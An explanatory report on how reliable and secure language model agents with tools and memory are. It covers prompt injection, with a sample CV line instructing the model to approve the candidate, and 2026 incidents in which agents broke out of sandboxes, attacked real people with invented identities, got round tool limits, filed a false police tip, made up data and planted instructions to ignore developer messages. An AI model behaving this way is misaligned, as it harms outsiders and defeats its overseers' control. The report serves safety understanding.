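# Predictability and security of language model systems with tools, memory and continual learning

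## What are these systems, and how can they learn after release?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes how likely every possible next token is. It computes these likelihoods using numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally don't change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, notes that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

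People rarely use a model on its own. They use a system, which is the model plus the software, tools, permissions and stored data around it, usually through a browser or a terminal. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines a model as something that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models together with an interface to the outside and the configuration that connects them. An agent is a system that works towards a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again.

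The same model can be used in many systems. In a plain chat window, it can do little harm beyond producing bad text, but in a coding agent it can delete a folder. Developers test a particular version before release, but the system people then use may have different tools and permissions and a growing store of data. The rest of this report is about how far the test results apply to that system.

### One request, step by step

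Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI works. This is OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, and Bolin is one of its engineers. In his example the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The software assembles a prompt. First come a system message from OpenAI's server, the definitions of the available tools and a set of instructions for the particular model. A description of the agent's permissions follows, then any instructions that the user or the project keeps in files, then a note of the current folder. The sentence the user typed comes last. If a memory feature is on, notes from earlier sessions go into the prompt too.
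2. The server converts all of this into tokens and runs the model on them.
3. The model produces either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is itself only text: it names a tool and the arguments to use. In the example it asks for a shell command that prints the README.
4. Codex runs the command and appends both the call and its result to the prompt. The earlier prompt stays in place, word for word, as the beginning of the new one.
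5. The model runs again on the longer prompt. It may ask for another tool, and the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until it produces a message with no tool call in it.

Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so the server does not have to keep any of it between requests. What the agent found out earlier can affect its next step only because it is still in that text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents what happened.

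Bolin points out that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine. The closing message of a turn, such as "I added the diagram", only describes that work, so someone who reads only the message has not seen the work itself.

### Where the outside text comes from

Much of a prompt originates outside the conversation, and three terms cover most of the routes.

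Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adding them to the context window. Researchers at Meta introduced the best-known form, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. According to Transformer, it drew mostly academic interest at first but is now everywhere, including in any chatbot that searches the web.

A memory store is data outside the model that the system writes in one session and reads in a later one. Systems commonly read it back in two ways, and Anthropic documents both for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent keeps an index file of its own notes, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. Longer notes are in separate files, which the model opens when a task seems to need them. A stored note may therefore play no part in a given session.

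A tool connector links the system to an outside service, such as a mailbox or an issue tracker, and presents it to the model as a set of tools. Many connectors follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Connectors bring in text and let the system act on outside services, and the agent's own limits may not cover them. The Codex sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what commands can touch, applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Those servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation.

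### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the company's rules, the user's request, a stored note and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The pieces carry labels, but the labels are part of the input too. In OpenAI's interface, for example, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. Training makes a model likely to respect these labels, but no separate mechanism forces it to.

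David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model there is no data and there are no instructions, only the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs against the job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow someone other than its user or operator. Security researchers call the recruiter's case *indirect* because the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something that it would later process.

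Older telephone networks had the same underlying fault. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, says a redesign that became standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. He puts prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form field.

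David C agrees that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but objects to what people conclude from it. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its root with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat a piece of text as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, and both help, but neither builds that distinction into the model. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He has not proved this, but the way the models work gives good reason to take the forecast seriously.

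The user's standing rules also reach the model as text in its prompt. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session and adds it to the conversation as a message. Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee strict compliance, and recommends that anyone who needs to be certain an action is blocked use a hook, which is ordinary code that runs regardless of the model's output. Stored memories affect the next session in the same way, by being added to the prompt as text.

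### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels by what changes as they gain experience. They use *turn* for one round of input and output, and *session* for all the turns that share a context window. A system is frozen if it carries nothing from one query to the next. The other three levels are forms of continual learning (CL).

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Examples |
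|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | A model that answers isolated queries |
| In-context (CL1) | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A chat that builds on earlier turns |
| Storage-based (CL2) | A store outside the model | Across sessions, until an edit or deletion | Chat memory, skill files, agents that keep notes |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the way a system's parts connect | Across sessions, until further learning or a rollback | Mostly research designs |

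A system can combine any of these levels, and a chatbot with memory already has two. Stored data and weight changes can belong to a single user or feed one version shared by all users, where a mistake can spread much further.

Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights. It compares a chatbot with memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on his notes. The comparison is a fair description of how these systems work, but a broader definition of learning that includes memory is more helpful for predicting behaviour, because a system that consults its notes responds differently from one that has none.

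The paper's notation makes this exact. Let $s$ count sessions and $t$ count turns. The system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, the weights and other settings. Given an input $x$, it draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$$

After each turn the state changes in response to the input, the output and whatever feedback $r$ comes back from the environment, such as a user's complaint or an error message. With $U$ for the update mechanism, the step within a session is

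$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}, y_{s,t}, r_{s,t}).$$

In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at all times, so the distribution depends only on the input. In-context learning changes the part of $z$ that holds the conversation, which resets when a new session starts. With storage, some of the changes to $z$ carry over to later sessions. At the last level, the weights in $z$ also change.

### Why the same question gets different answers

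Answers can differ by chance or because $z$ differs. Even a frozen system draws its output from a distribution, so the same question can produce different wording or a different conclusion on two tries. A tester can measure this variation by asking many times and counting the answers. A difference in $z$ changes the distribution itself, so asking the release version a thousand times gives a precise estimate only of how that version answers, which can differ from how the system answers after $z$ has changed.

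OpenAI's demonstrations show how large the second effect can be. *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering on an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist that covers several brands and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names one trigger that suits the user's camera, housing and flash. Two people who type identical words can therefore get different advice, and this is usually intended.

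The same request can also get a different answer at a later date. "Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that goes through past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT has stored. After a trip ends, it can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to record that the user went. In OpenAI's example, a request for late takeaway food brings up places in Singapore with the old note and restaurants near the user's home with the updated one. This can happen without the user typing anything in between, so a log of the user's messages alone would not explain the change.

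An agent's outputs help determine its next inputs, either because people react to them or because the agent chooses which file to open or which page to visit. Two copies that start out identical can therefore read different things, store different notes and come to behave differently. A system's behavioural trajectory is the path it takes through such changes, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test trajectories rather than behaviour at a single point in time.

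They also distinguish kinds of change that people often group together as "memory". A camera model saved in the store is factual knowledge. A capability is something the system is able to do, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses a harmful request. Memory features exist mainly to hold facts and preferences, and experiments are needed to determine whether they also shift propensities.

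### One correction at each level

Suppose a coding assistant installs a software library with the package manager npm, and the developer replies that this project always uses a different one, pnpm.

A frozen system retains nothing. The developer's next query reaches the model without the correction, and npm is as likely as it was before.

With in-context learning, the correction stays in the context window, so the assistant will probably use pnpm for the rest of the session. Compaction may leave the correction out of the condensed history, so Anthropic advises users to put instructions that must persist in the project file. Even if the correction survives compaction, it is lost when the session ends.

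With storage, the assistant writes a note. Claude Code has a "feedback" category for corrections and for approaches that the user has confirmed. The assistant saves the note in a plain text file on the developer's machine, and Claude Code loads the index of notes into the context window at the start of the next session. The note applies only to that code repository on that computer, so a colleague's copy of the assistant does not get the correction unless someone adds the rule to the shared project file. The developer can open, change or delete the note. The model selects what to save and does not save something in every session, so it may not record the correction. A note in the context window makes the model more likely to use pnpm but does not guarantee it.

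If the correction changed the weights, the preference would apply even with an empty context window, and there would be no note to find or delete. The preference might also affect the developer's other projects, or other people's if all users shared one set of weights. The same change could alter behaviour unrelated to package managers. The dependable way to reverse it would be to restore an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which would also undo everything else the system had learned since that copy was saved.

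### What is in use in late 2026

Every mainstream chatbot and coding agent learns within a session. Storage has quickly become almost as common. ChatGPT gained its first memory feature in April 2024, a list of saved items that depended on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. The first version of dreaming followed in April 2025. The 2026 system, which OpenAI built for hundreds of millions of users, needs about a fifth as much computing power to serve to free accounts, and OpenAI has begun extending it to those accounts. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can now draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail.

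Anthropic made Claude's memory available to free users in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*, 2026). In July, the company replaced a daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations (Anthropic, *Release notes*). Memory is now on by default for free and paid individual plans (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Google's Gemini could already recall past conversations in August 2025 (Engadget, *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to*).

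At both OpenAI and Anthropic, stored material can outlive its source. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it.

Coding agents keep more of their state in files. Claude Code takes notes automatically by default in local sessions. In May 2026, Codex had a similar feature that was off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* describes a setting that stops the feature from using sessions with web searches or outside tools. Both products also use instruction files and skills. OpenAI's *Customization* defines a skill as a file of instructions plus optional scripts, reference documents and templates, so a skill can store a procedure, including code to run, as well as a fact.

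Ordinary use still rarely makes lasting changes to a model's weights. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network could do before. Hostile users could also easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's feedback. Google has published designs that try to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Titans keeps the main model frozen and updates a small memory module beside it, while Nested Learning updates different layers at different speeds. The test models for Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

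A user's correction can still reach the model's weights more slowly, through later retraining. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models if the account's setting allows it. The company then releases a new version, which it can test first. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their definition because systems updated this way do not adapt continuously and by themselves. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the maker of the coding tool Cursor retrains its model on usage data so often that releasing new versions begins to resemble continuous learning.

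## How predictable is an agent with tools when its model stays the same?

An agent with fixed weights and no memory store should be the easiest kind to predict, because it starts every run in the same state. If two runs of the same task differ, the difference must come from chance, the software around the model, or whatever the tools can reach.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that the design of an agent with tools isn't enough to predict everything it will do, because its surroundings are open-ended, partly hidden and often random. People therefore have to run it under different conditions and observe what it does. Most benchmarks do little of this. They report the share of tasks an agent got right, usually from one run per task, which can't distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time from one that fails at random.

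### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton, is the most systematic attempt to fill the gap. It takes its categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators want more from a system than good average performance. The paper was first posted in February 2026, and the later conference version covers models released up to the middle of that year and corrects a mistake in one of the calculations. Each of the paper's twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

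| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
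| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or field names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the result, task by task |
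| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they do occur |

Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where each task is run several times and $p$ is the share of its runs that succeed.

A task contributes 1 to the score if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy over five runs per task. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. Agent B solves every task in three of the five runs, so it scores 0.04. Agent A's owner can list the tasks not to give it, which isn't possible for agent B because its failures are spread across every task.

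Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one is only roughly independent. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 however its failures are distributed across tasks. Five runs per task is also a small sample, so an agent whose success on each run depended on a fair coin toss would score 0.2 on average, instead of the 0 it would approach with many runs.

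The predictability measure uses the agent's rating of its own confidence after each task. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user choose which answers to check. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. Let $c$ be the agent's confidence on a task, and let $y$ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The penalty for the task is $(c - y)^2$, and the score is 1 minus the average penalty.

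The agent that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84. It would score 0.8 if it always reported 100%, and 1 if it reported 100% when it succeeded and 0% when it failed.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation in one of every 25 tasks or a grave one in one of every 100. Averaging the safety score with the other dimensions would make rare, grave violations even harder to see.

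### Small gains over two years of releases

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an airline customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran every task five times as written, then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults that occurred with a probability of 20%.

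Accuracy rose over those 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The three companies' leading models scored similarly, so the problem isn't limited to one developer.

There has been some progress that the average doesn't show. Recent models state their confidence more accurately, and on τ-bench they break rules much less often than older models did, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most models also cope well with broken tools and rearranged data. Rewording an instruction can disrupt them more than a tool failure does. Many models are still sensitive to wording, though the degree varies a lot.

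Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, meaning that agents often failed on another try at a task they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and don't settle on one. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell successes from failures had not noticeably improved either, and it had got worse in some of the newest models.

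The direction of this result seems solid, but its size is less certain, because the study used only two benchmarks with one agent program each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues also tried to remove random sampling by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is, to zero. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have no such setting and ran on their defaults. Most newer models are reasoning models, so a like-for-like comparison might show more progress on consistency than the study did. However, the reasoning models were generally more reliable than the rest.

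Grading errors also affect measured predictability. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so confidently looks overconfident. Predictability scores rose for almost all agents after the faulty τ-bench tasks were removed, so errors in the tests caused some of the unreliability recorded earlier.

The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the question would disappear if models improved until agents reached 100% accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. But they reply that agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks.

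### What 90% means over repeated runs

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each run is independent of the others. The chance that eight runs out of eight succeed is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Researchers call this measure pass^8. Pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight, which for the same agent is $1 - 0.1^8$, a near certainty. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but pass^8 suits an airline whose agent handles eight refunds, because all eight need to be right. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight right, the agent would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time on each refund.

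The 43% figure is correct only if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, but tasks usually differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but its average chance of eight straight successes is 58%. If it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, the average chance of eight straight successes is 90%. If repeated runs of each task are independent, 43% is the lowest possible value for an agent with a 90% average success rate.

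Runs can also fail for a shared reason. When a website changes its layout or a supplier updates a tool, every run that day may fail. Eight successes in a row are then more likely than the 43% expected if runs failed independently, but so are days when every run fails. Using a second copy of the agent to check the first also gives less protection than independent failures would allow. Sometimes one run changes what the next one finds, as when an agent cancels a booking that a later run is supposed to amend. Memory links runs even more closely, including when nobody is attacking the system.

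The same multiplication applies within a run. If a task takes 50 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole sequence goes right only about 60% of the time. This estimate is crude. Agents often notice and repair mistakes, which raises the true figure, but an unnoticed mistake lowers it because the mistake stays in the prompt and every later step builds on it.

### Where the variation comes from

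Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation, since two runs can diverge at any token the software draws. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time, but runs can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then changes too.

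Repeating a request in a chat may only change the wording of the answer, but an agent may pick a different search term and then read different pages. Many runs in the Princeton study had sampling switched off, so Rabanser and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how reliable agents are at ordinary settings. Resource use can vary as well as results. They illustrate this with a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request.

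The outside world also changes between runs. Pages disappear, prices change, and a database that listed departure times first on Monday may list prices first on Tuesday. Benchmarks normally keep these conditions fixed to make scores comparable, so a good score can become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at intervals.

Errors then carry over into later steps. Suppose an agent is gathering evidence for a report and an overloaded search service returns an error. A robust agent tries again or uses another service, and mentions the gap in its report. A brittle one may treat the error as an empty result and write that no evidence exists. A person reading that report can't tell from it that the search service was overloaded.

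The software around a model can matter as much as a new generation of model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, almost 30 points lower. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified the 100% result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The choice of setup can also change which model appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is higher than Astra's score on the same setup but well below Astra's 100%. A benchmark score measures a model together with its software, so a customer who runs the same model in different software can't assume it will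 perform as well.

### Actions nobody asked for

A success rate doesn't measure how an agent achieved its result. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one through persuasion and the other through threats. This omission can be serious, because an agent may complete its task and also do something nobody wanted along the way. Rabanser and colleagues mention two commercial products that have done this, a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

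In 2026, much more serious cases came from laboratories' own tests, in which agents had more freedom than customers usually give them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, describes one of its own cases in its *Incident Report* (2026). The exercise measured hacking skill by having agents solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

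In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code, and tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The testers had set up the runs as separate trials, but open internet access let one run influence another.

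A human maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and it says only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes in several cases. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Detection took up to three days because the runs had no real-time monitoring.

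According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. The numbers are small and the test was unusual, but the difference between models suggests that the permissive conditions were only part of the cause.

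AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a later replay of the scenario in which AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it harder to predict an agent's behavior by questioning it, because a model can call an action harmful and still take it during a task.

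### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

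Detection was slow. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic deliberately included many kinds of run besides hacking tests, so four cases in 481 million transcripts should not be read as a failure rate.

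Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted signs that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is recklessness, meaning the model was willing to do harm to solve a narrow exercise. The company also concedes that the test misled its models. They were told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

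Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a further review published in October, covers less severe behaviour and sorts the cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee was supposed to protect, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

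The behaviour had minimal impact, but it was of a kind that can do harm. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. This happened in July, and the Philadelphia police marked the tip as spam. They called the two months that passed before anyone detected and reported it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If an officer had followed up the tip, the harm would have fallen on people with no connection to the test.

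### OpenAI's cases

The most severe case that OpenAI has disclosed became public in July 2026. Models under evaluation escaped their test environment, gained internet access and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached a limited amount of private data. In September, OpenAI began publishing less severe cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings data when it couldn't retrieve the real figures. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services after being told to use only local files. An unreleased model included instructions to ignore developer messages in its own summaries of earlier context, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

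Later that month, the company opened a website documenting nine incidents. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) notes that most of them happened during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The model's weights are still changing at that stage, so these incidents are weaker evidence about a finished model that stays the same. At least one was a deliberate demonstration under controlled conditions, but others look much like the incidents at AISI and Anthropic. In May, for example, an internal model used a private credential to see another team's work on a maths problem after being told twice to work only locally.

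Incidents took anywhere from minutes to months to detect or disclose. When an internal research model escaped its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and staff stopped the run in under three hours. The earliest of the six incidents in Fried and Sabin's report dates from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard of it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

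Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have argued that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. This is true of the AISI agent, which could not have reached any outsider if its network connection had been closed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blames both missing controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. His explanation seems closer to the truth, because missing controls alone don't explain why one model went out of bounds in a fifth of its runs at AISI while five others never did.

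### What the laboratories changed

Most of the immediate changes restrict access and speed up detection. For this kind of test, AISI now has to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations after its October review.

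Anthropic also asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because a configuration mistake can make the second sentence false, which gives the model a reason to doubt whether the rest of the setup is real.

OpenAI concentrated on disclosure. Any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI also decided not to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Last Week in AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that internal testers had found more deception and a tendency to act without asking permission.

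Changes to training are meant to alter the behaviour itself. Anthropic suspects that its models learned part of it from flawed training tasks, which rewarded them for cheating or could not be solved honestly. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not show that this caused the actual incidents. In a review that spring, Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

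Later models have done better. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to get around boundaries 85% less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, and that all its attempts were of low severity. In November, the company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This large improvement within a few months fits the Princeton finding that newer models break fewer rules even where their consistency has stalled.

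A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that runs many times a day. If the scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50% over 22 scenarios and 96% over 100. The scenarios were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. It is hard to say how much lower, partly because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

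## How does accumulated memory change behaviour when nobody attacks?

An agent with a memory store doesn't start every run in the same state, because notes from earlier tasks are added to its prompt. Its behaviour can therefore change from week to week even when its weights stay the same and all the notes come from ordinary, harmless work.

### From a finished task to the next decision

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of memory works. After a task, the agent condenses the record of its actions and some feedback on how they turned out into a short note, then stores it. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant notes and adds them to the prompt.

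In a simulated household, the notes are bland advice, typically to find an object before trying to use it or to break a task into smaller steps. This is good advice for almost any task, including tasks the agent should refuse. In one test, the instruction was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent judged all three of its notes useful and wrote a step-by-step plan for doing it.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

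Zhao and colleagues tested seven models with two memory designs from earlier research. Agent Workflow Memory builds its notes in advance and doesn't change them, while ReasoningBank keeps adding notes as the agent works. With the first design, the agents built their memories from harmless tasks, either 812 on simulated websites, such as a shop and a forum, or 269 household chores.

The researchers then ran three safety benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases, and SafeAgentBench supplied 269 hazardous household instructions. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of test attempts that produce the unsafe result. The name is a little misleading here, because there is no outside attacker and the agent is doing something it should have declined to do. The table gives this rate without memory and with notes from Agent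 Workflow Memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
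| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Percentage points are a better guide than relative increases to how much extra harm to expect. With memory, the share of BrowserART's 100 harmful tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%. Both are relative increases of about 35%, but memory led GPT-4o to carry out 13 more tasks and Claude only six more.

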